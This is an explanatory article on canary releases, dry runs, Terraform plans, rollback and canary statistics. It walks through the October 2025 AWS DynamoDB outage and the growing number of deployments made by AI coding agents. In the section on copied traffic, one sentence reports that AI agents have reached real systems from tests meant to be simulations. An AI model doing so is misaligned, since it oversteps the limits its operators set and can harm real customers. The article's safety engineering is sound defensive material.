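# Canary releases, feature flags and rollback in software deployment, and their use for actions by AI systems

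## Why changes break running systems

Software engineers use canary releases, feature flags and rollback to limit the harm a bad change can do to a running service. In a canary release, engineers first apply the change to a small part of the service for a limited time and compare that part with the rest. A feature flag is a switch that the program reads while running, and it turns a feature on or off for chosen users. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its code or configuration. Operators of large websites, payment systems and cloud platforms rely on all three because they assume that some changes will be bad and that they won't know in advance which ones. AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools, such as by running commands or calling other services, have begun to change running systems themselves, so the same methods now matter for them.

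### Many machines, one change

A large online service runs on many computers. When someone opens a shopping site, a load balancer (a machine that distributes incoming requests) passes the request to one of perhaps hundreds of servers, all running the same program. That server may in turn call other services to check a password, look up a price or charge a card, and each of those has its own group of machines. This arrangement handles far more traffic than one computer could, and it provides redundancy because the load balancer sends requests to the other servers if one fails.

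Redundancy works very well as long as machines fail separately. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), illustrates this in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* with a machine that is down for one month a year, and so is available about 92% of the time. If there are two such machines and either can carry the load alone, both are down only 1/12 × 1/12 of the time, so availability rises to 99.3%. A third machine raises it above 99.9%. But if the machines tend to fail together, availability drops back to 92% however many there are. Power cuts and broken cables can take out several machines at once, but Brooker counts software deployments among the dominant causes of simultaneous failures. A deployment can put the same defect on every server in every data centre within minutes.

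Changes to a running service are of four kinds. The most familiar is a code change, in which programmers write a new version and automated tools build it into a program file (a "binary") and install it on the servers. A configuration change alters settings or files that control what the software does, such as a time limit or a rule for routing traffic, without changing its code. A data change affects the records a service keeps, or the files that programs generate from those records for other programs to use. The last kind is an action by automation, as when a script adds servers at a busy hour or deletes records it classifies as obsolete. These kinds overlap in practice, since one program can generate a file as data and another can read it as configuration.

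Several of the worst recent outages started with something other than a code change, although code gets most of the scrutiny. The software blogger paddo (2026) reviews three of them in *The Rollback Is the Product*, using the post-mortems that the companies published afterward. At AWS in October 2025, two copies of the same automation fell out of step while updating internet address records, and one deleted a record that had just gone live. A major database service was down for nearly three hours, and the knock-on effects lasted about fourteen. Ten days later, a valid customer configuration triggered an outage of eight and a half hours at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for routing web traffic. In November, a change to database permissions at the network company Cloudflare produced an oversized data file, which crashed the software that read it. All three outages also required a defect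 in code, as paddo points out. Each defect had passed its tests and done no harm until another kind of change triggered it.

Brooker uses "deployment" for every change to a live system, including the actions of human operators. It is more useful here to limit the word to installing a new version of code, configuration or data on running machines. Release means exposing users to new behaviour, which can happen later. A shop might install the code for a new checkout page on Monday with the page switched off, watch for crashes, and show the page to its first customers on Thursday. If the servers run out of memory on Monday, the deployment is at fault and no customer has seen the new page. If the page miscalculates sales tax on Thursday, the shop can hide it again without removing the installed code. Many teams still deploy and release in one step, so they have to undo both when either goes wrong.

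### How often change is the trigger

The best-known figures come from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to its *Site Reliability Workbook* that covers thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017. Google's engineers write these on a standard template with a field for the trigger, the event that set off the outage. New program versions ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of outages and configuration pushes 31%. Changes in user behaviour were third at 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

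These numbers are historical and come from one unusually well-equipped company. The eight listed triggers add up to exactly 100%, so the percentages probably exclude outages with rarer triggers. Nobody can calculate the risk of a single push from these numbers without knowing how many pushes succeeded. The same appendix separates triggers from root causes, so a push can be the trigger of an outage whose cause is years old. The most common root causes are software faults, at about 41%, followed by failures in the development process, at 20%.

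*Incidents*, a smaller analysis from outside Google, finds a lower share, with changes triggering about a third of the impact. Software deployments made up roughly half of that third, and the rest came from manual changes, configuration and experiments on users. Google counted outages, whereas *Incidents* weighed their impact and notes that another sample might produce different triggers. Both studies rank change as the most common trigger, but the figure of "two thirds of outages" describes Google in the 2010s.

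### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Even when a team tests every change before release, some defects reach production (the live system that real users depend on). Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the same workbook, gives two reasons: test environments are never identical to production, and tests rarely cover every possible case. A test environment usually has fewer machines, less data and no real customers. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so tests on a lightly used copy of the service will miss them.

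Tests cannot cover every case. A program with only twenty independent on/off settings has more than a million combinations, even before counting the possible inputs. The Azure outage came from this kind of gap in testing. Microsoft had a staged rollout, which gives a change to successively larger groups, and a saved copy of a known-good configuration. According to paddo, it lacked a test in which two versions of its control system worked on the same configuration.

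Brooker adds that tests catch the trivial problems, so those that reach production are subtle and may take hours to show up in error rates or logs. Even an improvement can do harm, because speeding up one component may move the bottleneck somewhere harder to see.

Operators cannot avoid the problem by leaving a service unchanged. It needs security patches, sometimes within hours of an attacker learning about a flaw, and fixes for existing defects. Google advises releasing often, because each release then contains fewer changes and is easier to undo.

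### Measuring the damage

Engineers set the acceptable amount of failure with a service level objective, a numerical reliability target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits in a given period. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% objective permits 43.2 minutes in which every request fails. If only one request in five fails, the budget lasts five times as long, or 216 minutes.

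An error budget lets a team decide how cautious to be by calculating how much more failure its reliability target allows in a given period. The team can take risks with new versions while most of the budget remains, but once it is used up, the team has a reason to hold new features back until the period ends. Google regards 100% reliability as the wrong target for any service.

What a single bad change costs depends largely on its blast radius, the share of users, machines or data that one failure can harm. As a rough rule:

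damage ≈ share exposed × severity × duration

Severity here is the fraction of exposed requests that fail, and the result is in minutes of total failure, the same unit as the budget. In an example from Google's chapter, a defective version fails 20% of requests, which produces a 20% error rate if everyone receives it but an overall error rate of 1% if only a canary with 5% of the traffic does. Adding durations to that example shows how the factors combine under a 99.9% objective.

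| How the bad version went out | Share | Severity | Duration | Damage | Part of the 30-day budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, fixed after an hour | 100% | 20% | 60 min | 12 min | 28% |
| To everyone, switched off quickly | 100% | 20% | 5 min | 1 min | 2.3% |
| To a canary, fixed after an hour | 5% | 20% | 60 min | 36 sec | 1.4% |
| To a canary, switched off quickly | 5% | 20% | 5 min | 3 sec | 0.1% |

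The practices reduce different factors in this calculation. A preview, which shows what a change would do before anyone carries it out, can stop a bad change altogether. Canaries and staged rollouts reduce the share exposed, as do cells, which are independent copies of a whole service that each serve a fixed group of customers. Brooker states that releasing in increments shrinks a failure's blast radius but does not change its probability. Rollback shortens the duration, as do kill switches, which are controls built in beforehand to turn off a feature or process quickly. Severity depends more on how engineers design the software. For example, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that a system that receives suspect new configuration keep running on the old one until a person approves the change.

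The rule is crude because it wrongly assumes that traffic is even, that all requests are equally important, and that the three factors are independent. A smaller share can mean a longer duration. In Google's example, the canary's errors barely show on a graph of the whole service, so a team that watches only the total may take much longer to notice them. The rule's worst gap is harm that outlasts the fault. If a bad version corrupts, loses or leaks data, bringing back the old version does not repair the damage, as Brooker stresses. The duration then continues until somebody restores the data, or indefinitely if the data leaked.

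### More changes, from AI agents

The number of changes is rising steeply, and AI agents account for much of the rise. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, said in a June 2026 press release that coding agents triggered more than half of deployments to its infrastructure, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier. An earlier company post, *Agentic Infrastructure*, had put the share at over 30% and reported that weekly deployments had doubled in three months. Vercel sells hosting for agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the trend. Its count of about six million deployments a day also includes previews, which are temporary copies that a developer looks at before anything goes live, and agents create many of them. For that reason, paddo reads the figure as evidence of who starts changes, not of what reaches users.

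Data from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, show the same trend. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before the changes join the main code. GitHub's annual statistical report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to September. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of that month's pull requests, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million in September, about six times the March number. Those figures imply that the total number of pull requests at least doubled in six months, so the agents' work added to other people's work rather than replacing it. An outside count, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), found a lower share, with a visible agent mark on 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. That method misses agents that leave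 no public mark and excludes private projects, so the gap is not surprising.

It is unclear whether human review has kept up. Of agent-drafted pull requests, 87% touch several files, compared with 79% of others, which gives reviewers more to read (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Two industry data sets that paddo cites are more worrying. Faros AI found in records from 22,000 developers that changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. Neither data set follows individual changes from review to failure, so they do not establish that AI-written code caused the rise in incidents.

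High traffic can also break a service directly. Several GitHub services were down for more than seven hours in August 2026. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that the company blamed a component that failed to scale with record traffic, and ruled out a code or configuration change. A canary release would therefore not have caught the failure.

For most services, the more common problem is the number of changes. Suppose that one change in a thousand causes a failure like the first in the table, which uses up 12 minutes of budget. A team that makes 20 changes a day will have one such failure every fifty days and stay well within a 99.9% objective. At 200 changes a day, it will have six in thirty days, which use 72 minutes when the budget is 43. To bring the total damage back to its earlier level, the team needs changes that fail a tenth as often, or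 failures that do a tenth of the damage.

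## Previewing a change: dry runs and plan-then-apply

In a dry run, a tool shows what a change would do without making it. In plan-then-apply, the tool writes out the changes it intends to make, a person or program approves them, and the tool then makes only those changes. Engineers often use both methods for infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases a service runs on, where a single wrong command can delete years of records.

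### How Terraform plans a change

Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool from HashiCorp, starts from text files in which engineers describe the servers and databases they want. It also keeps a state file, which records the objects it manages and their settings. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first updates this record by reading the real objects, a step called the refresh. It then compares the record with the engineers' files and, without changing the real objects, proposes actions that would make them match the files.

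The refresh detects changes that people have made by hand. If an engineer enlarged a server during an outage and forgot to update the files, the refresh picks up the new size and the plan includes shrinking it back to its old size. Engineers can skip the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong.

The engineer can save the plan to a file for colleagues to review. When someone applies that file, Terraform makes only the listed changes, even later or on a different machine. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* notes that Terraform prompts for approval before applying a plan it has just computed, but applies a saved plan immediately. A team that automates the process therefore has to add an approval step between saving the plan and applying it. The team also has to restrict access to the file, which contains passwords in readable form even when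 Terraform hides them on screen.

### A small edit that destroys a database

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database at AWS, and an engineer turns on disk encryption by changing one word in a file from "false" to "true". The same edit corrects a label on a web server. AWS can encrypt this kind of database only when creating it, so Terraform has to replace it. Shortened, the plan would look like this:

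```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    ~ address           = "orders.example.com" -> (known after apply)
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
  }

# aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
    ~ tags = { "team" = "shpo" -> "shop" }
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

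The symbol `~` marks a change to an existing object, and `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the object and then create a new one. A reviewer who reads only the encryption line will see a security improvement, but the new database, though correctly configured, will not contain the orders. Terraform does not track the rows inside a database, so the plan would look the same for an empty test copy. The quickest warning is the plan's last line, which should end in "0 to destroy" if the edit is meant only to adjust settings. The safe route here is to copy the data into a new encrypted database and move the shop to it.

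Teams add guards because reviewers miss things. Deletion protection is a setting on the database, and while it is on, AWS refuses every request to delete the database. Terraform's similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, makes it reject any plan that would destroy the marked object. That setting is part of the object's description, so an engineer who deletes the whole description also removes the guard. AWS deletion protection still blocks the deletion in that case, but only while the plan is being applied, when Terraform may already have made other changes.

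A policy check works earlier. Terraform can write the plan in a machine-readable format, so a program can reject, for example, any plan that deletes a database without a second person's approval. Terraform lists a replacement as two actions, "delete" and "create", so a rule that matches only a lone "delete" will miss it. A rule that checks only the planned end result will also miss it, because that result is an encrypted database. The same check can screen plans that AI agents draft.

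### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, lets engineers preview single requests. Engineers normally send descriptions of what they want to run to a central server, which checks and stores them. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduced a way to mark a request as a dry run. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, the server then fills in default values, applies the operators' own rules and checks the result as usual, but does not store it. It returns the object it would have stored, or the error.

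Some of those rules run in separate programs that might have side effects, such as reserving a network address. If a dry run would trigger a program not marked as safe for dry runs, Kubernetes rejects the whole request, as its design document, *KEP-576*, proposed. Skipping the program would make the preview incomplete. A dry run also requires the same permissions as the real request, so operators cannot let someone preview a change without also letting them make it.

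In Kubernetes, most of the work begins after the new description is stored, when other components read it and start programs. The Knative project, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, lists this as a limit of dry runs, which start no programs and contact no outside systems. A request can therefore pass a dry run even if the program it names would crash at startup.

### Copied traffic

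Operators can see how a new version behaves by using traffic teeing, also known as shadow running. They send copies of incoming requests to the new version while the live version handles the originals. Users receive the live version's answers, and operators discard the new version's, perhaps after comparing the two. Google considers the copied traffic representative but the method often harder to set up than a simple canary. Shared components can also distort the results. If both versions use the same cache (a store of recent answers), one may find answers that the other put there and look faster than it is.

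Discarding an answer does not undo what the program did to produce it. In Google's example, engineers test a billing system with artificial requests, and the system might contact card companies, which would then charge real customers. If the engineers use copies of real requests instead, a customer's purchase could go through twice. They can block the connection to the card companies, but then they have not tested that part of the program. They also need to check that the block works, and AI agents have since reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be simulations.

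### What a plan leaves out

Some values do not exist until the change happens. In the sample plan, the new database's address is "known after apply", so a reviewer cannot check any other setting that depends on it. The Kubernetes documentation likewise warns against relying on the names, identifiers and network addresses that a dry run returns, because the real request will probably produce different ones.

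A plan also covers only what the tool can detect. HashiCorp describes a case in which Terraform lacked permission to read existing objects and so proposed creating them again. In another HashiCorp support case, a failed run left a real object missing from the state file. Newer versions of Terraform also leave out changes that people have made by hand unless those changes are relevant to the proposed ones, according to IBM, which owns HashiCorp.

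Long plans are hard to review. HashiCorp explains that when one object refers to another, a planned change to the first also causes a change to the second, so a one-line edit can produce pages of output. If most of that output is harmless every time, reviewers will probably start to skim and could miss a replaced database, which takes up no more space than a corrected label. Smaller changes help, as does a summary that lists deletions first.

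Finally, the system can change between planning and application. Terraform partly guards against this, as a HashiCorp forum user explains in kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Terraform numbers each new version of its state file and stores the number in the saved plan. It will not apply the plan if the numbers no longer match. This detects changes made by another Terraform run in the meantime, but not an engineer's manual change to the database, because that leaves the state file unchanged.

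### The AWS outage of October 2025

A stale plan set off the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, in a system where software both made the plans and applied them. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs connect to DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address of a load balancer. The set of load balancers changes often, so AWS automates updates to the DNS records.

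AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this automation. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists which should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor applies the plans. Three copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated a list of endpoints, the names that customers connect to, one by one, and retried whenever another Enactor was updating the same endpoint. On 19 October one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained why in a later talk, transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each Enactor needed a lock (temporary exclusive permission) to update an endpoint, and this one failed to get it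 several times in a row, waiting after each attempt.

Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The delayed Enactor's check had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, even though that plan was now live. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the main name for DynamoDB in the region no longer led to any address.

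The next plan should have repaired the record. But with each update, the Enactor also saved a pointer to the previous live plan so that operators could roll back to it. According to Howard, the code could not handle a pointer to a missing plan, and every later update failed. Many of the engineers' repair tools also needed a working Enactor. One alarm identified the cause directly but got lost among hundreds of others, and the records had long random names that were hard to read under pressure. Surfing Complexity's blog post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) criticises the talk for drawing no lesson about making the next incident easier to diagnose.

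Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records at 2:25. Customers could reconnect by 2:40.

The rest of the recovery took much longer. Virtual servers already running on EC2, AWS's server rental service, were unaffected, but customers could not start new ones. The software that manages EC2's physical machines needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each machine every few minutes. By the time DynamoDB came back, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managing software. The restarts cleared its queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

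New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a connection until 10:36 AM. The backlog also caused health checks on AWS's load balancers to wrongly report working machines as faulty, and these were removed from service until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 AM. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM, and AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. The DNS fault itself accounted for only about a fifth of that time. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning. Outside AWS, heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage disrupted Prime video streaming and Amazon Music and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

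AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it worked on a fix. This was safe because the existing addresses stayed in place when the automation stopped. Howard's team had a fix by 22 October, installed it in one region on the 24th, and had it everywhere by the 28th.

### Checking freshness at the moment of application

The Enactor checked that its plan was fresh, but it checked too early. Murat Demirbas's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the failure in TLA+, a language for describing a system so precisely that a program can test every possible order of events. When Demirbas modeled an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, the failure never occurred. It appeared when the model had separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, because another Enactor could then act between them. AWS built its own model after the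 outage and found that the original design was correct, but the code had drifted away from it over the years.

The lock could not prevent the failure either. It stopped two Enactors from updating an endpoint at once, but the delayed Enactor had properly obtained the lock when it wrote the old plan. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a related danger, in which a program pauses while holding a lock and writes outdated data when it resumes. A delayed program may be unable to detect that it is late, so the system receiving the change has to check. Hazelcast, a data storage product, issues a higher number with each new lock, and the receiving system can reject a write that carries an older number. Kubernetes makes a similar check when an update includes the version of the object it is based on, and returns a "conflict" error if the object has since changed.

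In the DynamoDB case, a rule like this would have compared the plan's number with the live plan's in the same step that wrote the record. The clean-up would have needed a separate check that the plan it was about to delete was not in use. Comparing numbers would also block a deliberate return to an old plan, so operators would have to reissue its contents under a new number.

Plans that people approve can also go stale, usually over a longer period. If a reviewer approves a Terraform plan on Friday and the pipeline applies it on Monday, other changes may have been made over the weekend. The pipeline can compute a second plan just before applying the first, compare the two, and send the new one to the reviewer if they differ. This shortens the time between planning and applying from days to seconds or minutes, but changes can still occur in that time, so the database still needs its deletion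 protection.

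## Running a canary: size, metrics and verdict

A reviewer who approves an accurate, up-to-date plan may still not know whether the new version will work for real customers. To find out, engineers run the new version as a canary and compare it with a control group that still runs the old one. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds before it harmed people.

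### The procedure

Suppose a shop's website runs on 40 servers that together receive 200 requests a second. The engineers install the new version on two of them. The load balancer sends every server an equal share, so the canary handles 5% of the traffic, or ten requests a second.

Those two servers should be typical of the forty. Google points out that any large group of machines contains outliers, such as overloaded machines or ones on a congested part of the network. The metrics from a canary on an outlier reflect the machine as much as the new version. The requests should be typical too. A canary that runs only at night will miss the load and the kinds of request that arrive at noon.

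Next, the engineers choose a control group. It is better to start two more servers with the old version at the same time as the canary than to use the other 38 servers, which Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* advises against. (Spinnaker is an open-source deployment tool built by Netflix and Google.) A server that has run for weeks has a full cache and may answer faster than one that started a minute ago, whichever version it runs. The two new servers should also get the same amount and type of traffic as the canary, so that only the version differs.

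The engineers then compare the two groups over the same period. If the canary is clearly worse, they put the old version back on its servers. Otherwise, they extend the new version to a larger group.

Comparing the canary with the control group requires separate metrics for each. In Google's example of a faulty canary with 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service was only 1%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. The error rate was 20% in the canary and almost zero in the control group. The monitoring system therefore has to record which version handled each request.

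Services that process long jobs need a longer canary. For a video encoder, it has to last at least as long as one video takes to encode. Google also recommends keeping all the steps of a job on machines from the same group, since otherwise both versions work on it and nobody can tell which one caused a fault.

### Comparing at the same time

Some teams replace the old version everywhere and compare metrics from before and after the release. This is risky because it exposes every customer to the new version, and because traffic varies so much over time. A team that releases on Monday morning may be comparing a working day with a weekend, and will struggle to tell whether the new version or heavier traffic slowed the program.

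Blue/green deployment also has the weakness of relying on a before-and-after comparison. Engineers keep two complete copies of a system, install the new version on the idle copy and then switch all the traffic to it. Switching back is easy, but the second copy doubles the number of machines. Google suggests moving the traffic gradually instead, so that both copies serve customers at once and the old one acts as the control group.

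Fixed limits have a similar problem. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that checks every code and configuration change at Meta. Engineers can set a fixed limit on a metric, such as an error rate below 1%, or compare the canary with a control group. The paper reports that comparison is more useful for most purposes, because a traffic peak affects both groups alike, whereas a fixed limit must be tuned carefully to avoid false alarms at busy hours.

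Metrics that cover a long period can also include data from before the change. Suppose a canary runs for 30 minutes and the team judges it by the error rate over the past hour. The old version was running for half of that hour, so an unrelated burst of errors before the deployment can make a good canary fail. A bad canary can pass too, because if the new version fails 20% of requests and the old one almost none, the hourly error rate for those servers will be only about 10%. The period a metric covers should be no longer than the canary.

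Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. If two overlap, some servers may have both changes, or one change may reach the other's control group. Overlap also makes it harder for engineers to tell what is running where, which matters most in an emergency. Running canaries one at a time limits how long each can last. A team that releases 20 times a day, around the clock, can give each canary at most 72 minutes.

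### Choosing what to measure

Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice and keeping the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. For the shop, the best two are probably failed requests and response time. Processor use is a weaker choice, because a new version can use more processing power without causing problems for users.

A good metric also has to be attributable to the change. Total processor use on a server includes every other program running there, so a better metric is the processor time that the shop's own program spends on each request. The number of "404" (page not found) errors, for example, jumps when somebody shares a mistyped link on a popular forum. Google's remedy is to leave such codes out of the comparison and have a separate program regularly request a page that ought to exist.

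A new version can make a service worse for some users without changing the average of a metric. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives an example from Netflix, which measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A new version might leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer. Viewers with slow connections, who already wait the longest, would then be more likely to give up on the service. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays.

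Each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team runs twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, and reverts the change if any test reports one. The chance that a harmless version passes all twelve is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the team will revert nearly half of its harmless releases.

Teams can add less reliable metrics later in a canary. Google suggests starting with a very small canary and checking for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, then enlarging the canary and checking subtler metrics. Meta's engineers can also set a check to skip the smallest canaries, which provide too little data for a conclusion.

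### How many requests are enough

A team can calculate how much data it needs before it starts. Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan a drug trial, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

```
n = [ a × √(2p(1−p)) + b × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here n is the number of requests in each group, p₁ is the error rate of the old version, p₂ is the error rate the team wants to be able to detect, and p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The values of a and b depend on how often the team accepts being wrong. With a = 1.960, the test reports a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time (the "5% level"). With b = 0.842, it detects a real rise from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time ("80% power").

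Suppose the shop's old version fails 0.1% of requests and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.2%. The formula gives about 23,500 requests per group, which take about 39 minutes at ten requests a second. The team should then expect about 24 errors in the control group and 47 in the canary, a difference that chance rarely produces. After only 1,000 requests per group, it should expect one error in the control group and two in the canary, which is almost no evidence of a rise.

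The size of the fault makes an enormous difference:

| Error rate of the new version (old version: 0.1%) | Requests needed per group | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 35 | 3.5 seconds |
| 1% | about 1,060 | just under 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.11% | about 1.65 million | 46 hours |

The top row is rough because the formula is an approximation that works poorly for so few requests. A canary will reveal a badly broken version almost at once, while a rise of a tenth in the error rate could take two days to detect. With a larger control group that has 19 times the canary's traffic, the canary needs about 10,700 requests instead of 23,500 to detect the rise to 0.2%. But the shop would then have to compare the canary with its long-running servers, which have full caches.

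All these figures depend on requests failing independently. But one customer with an unusual account may retry a failing page thirty times, so a cautious team will collect more data than the formula requires.

### What a clean result rules out

Some faults, such as charging a customer twice, should never happen. A canary that handles n requests without such a fault may still have it, but the larger n is, the rarer the fault is likely to be.

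Let p be the share of requests that trigger it. The chance that n requests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

By the "rule of three", after n clean requests the team can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 3 in n requests. To rule out a fault that hits one request in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 clean requests, which its canary takes eight hours and twenty minutes to serve. The 39-minute canary rules out only faults more common than about one in 7,800 requests.

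The rule applies separately to each kind of request. If one request in 500 involves a gift card, the 39-minute canary handles about 47 gift card requests. Even if none of them fail, the true failure rate for gift card payments could still be 6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. A canary's error count calls for the same caution. If the shop's program charges the wrong price and logs the sale as a success, the error count will stay at zero however many requests the canary handles.

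### Looking at the results early

The calculation for the rise to 0.2% assumes that the team checks the results once, after collecting the planned number of requests. Engineers want to check sooner because a bad canary harms customers for as long as it runs, but each extra check makes them more likely to see a difference that is due only to chance. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical and tested them after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 pairs. A common test set at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100.

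Netflix solves this with a sequential test, which remains valid however often anyone checks the results. For each version, the test estimates the share of videos that start within any given delay, with a margin of error wide enough to hold at every moment of the experiment. It reports a difference once the two versions' margins no longer overlap. The test raised no false alarms in the same simulations, but it is less precise. After 5,000 readings, its margin is about 4.0 percentage points either way, compared with 2.1 for a similar method that allows only one look, so small differences take longer to confirm.

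The test detects large faults much faster than Netflix's earlier method. In one real canary, it detected longer starting delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. The earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The playback bug also shows why one metric is not enough. A video that never starts has no starting delay, so Netflix found the bug by counting successful starts.

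### How software reaches a verdict

By 2018 Google was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day with its Canary Analysis Service. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how a separate rollout tool sets up the canary and specifies which machines the service should compare and when. The service collects at least five minutes of data, runs its checks and returns "pass", "fail" or, if it can't reach a verdict, "none". The rollout tool then continues, reverts the change or alerts a person. Google left out any probability or confidence score because every rollout tool would have needed its own rule for acting on it.

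One failed check fails the whole evaluation. To limit false alarms, the service keeps a history of how each check has turned out for similar changes and ignores failures that are normal for that program. This is dangerous if an engineer keeps retrying a bad version, because the service eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal.

Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source tool for the same job, in April 2018. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), engineers at the time commonly judged new releases by reading logs and graphs themselves. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a typical setup with three new servers for the canary and three for the control group, while the existing servers keep running unchanged.

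Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes Kayenta's default method. For each metric, Kayenta takes a series of readings from both groups and applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the readings together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. It also estimates the typical difference between the groups, with a 98% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true difference). Kayenta treats the difference as real only if the whole interval is further from zero than a quarter of the estimate. For example, if the canary's response times are an estimated 20 milliseconds longer, the whole interval must be above 5 milliseconds. An interval of 8 to 32 milliseconds therefore counts as a real rise, while one of 2 to 38 doesn't because part of it is below 5.

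The team can also set a minimum size for the difference, such as a 20% rise in the average. A metric then fails only if the difference is both large enough and statistically significant. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% but the metric still passes, because the readings vary too much for the test to rule out chance.

Kayenta then calculates a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average across groups of metrics that the team defines. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed. Spinnaker suggests a three-hour canary with an hourly analysis of at least 50 readings per metric. As starting points, it recommends stopping the canary at once if any analysis scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 in the last one. Teams can also send scores between the two thresholds to a person. These numbers are conventions, and Spinnaker recommends adjusting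 them by experiment. An example in the documentation of Argo Rollouts, another deployment tool, uses 75 and 90.

Averaging can hide a serious failure. If a team puts twenty metrics in one group and only payment errors get worse, the score is 95 and the canary passes, although Google's service would have failed it. To prevent this, Kayenta lets teams mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it sets the whole score to zero.

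Missing data can also produce a false pass. Kayenta can treat missing error counts as zeros, which is sensible for a program that reports only when something goes wrong. But a canary that has stopped reporting will also appear to have no errors. The team should include at least one metric that always has data, such as the number of requests handled, and set Kayenta to fail that metric if the data are missing.

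### From verdict to action

A canary can prevent a bad release only if the rollout stops when the canary fails. In April 2016 Google retired an unused block of internet addresses, and a timing problem left two configuration files inconsistent. A software bug then produced a configuration with none of the addresses for Google's server rental service. According to Google Cloud's incident report, the canary step, which tried the configuration at a single site, correctly found it unsafe. DatacenterDynamics' *series of issues cause google cloud outage* explains that a second bug made the software ignore the warning and begin the full rollout.

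Six months later, a canary for another Google network configuration raised an alert, but it was "not sufficiently precise" for the engineer on duty to stop the rollout immediately, according to Google, quoted in The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016). The change spread to more sites until further alerts led to a halt. An alert is easier to act on if it names the failing metric and shows both groups' figures. Meta's system now sends these details to the service's owner.

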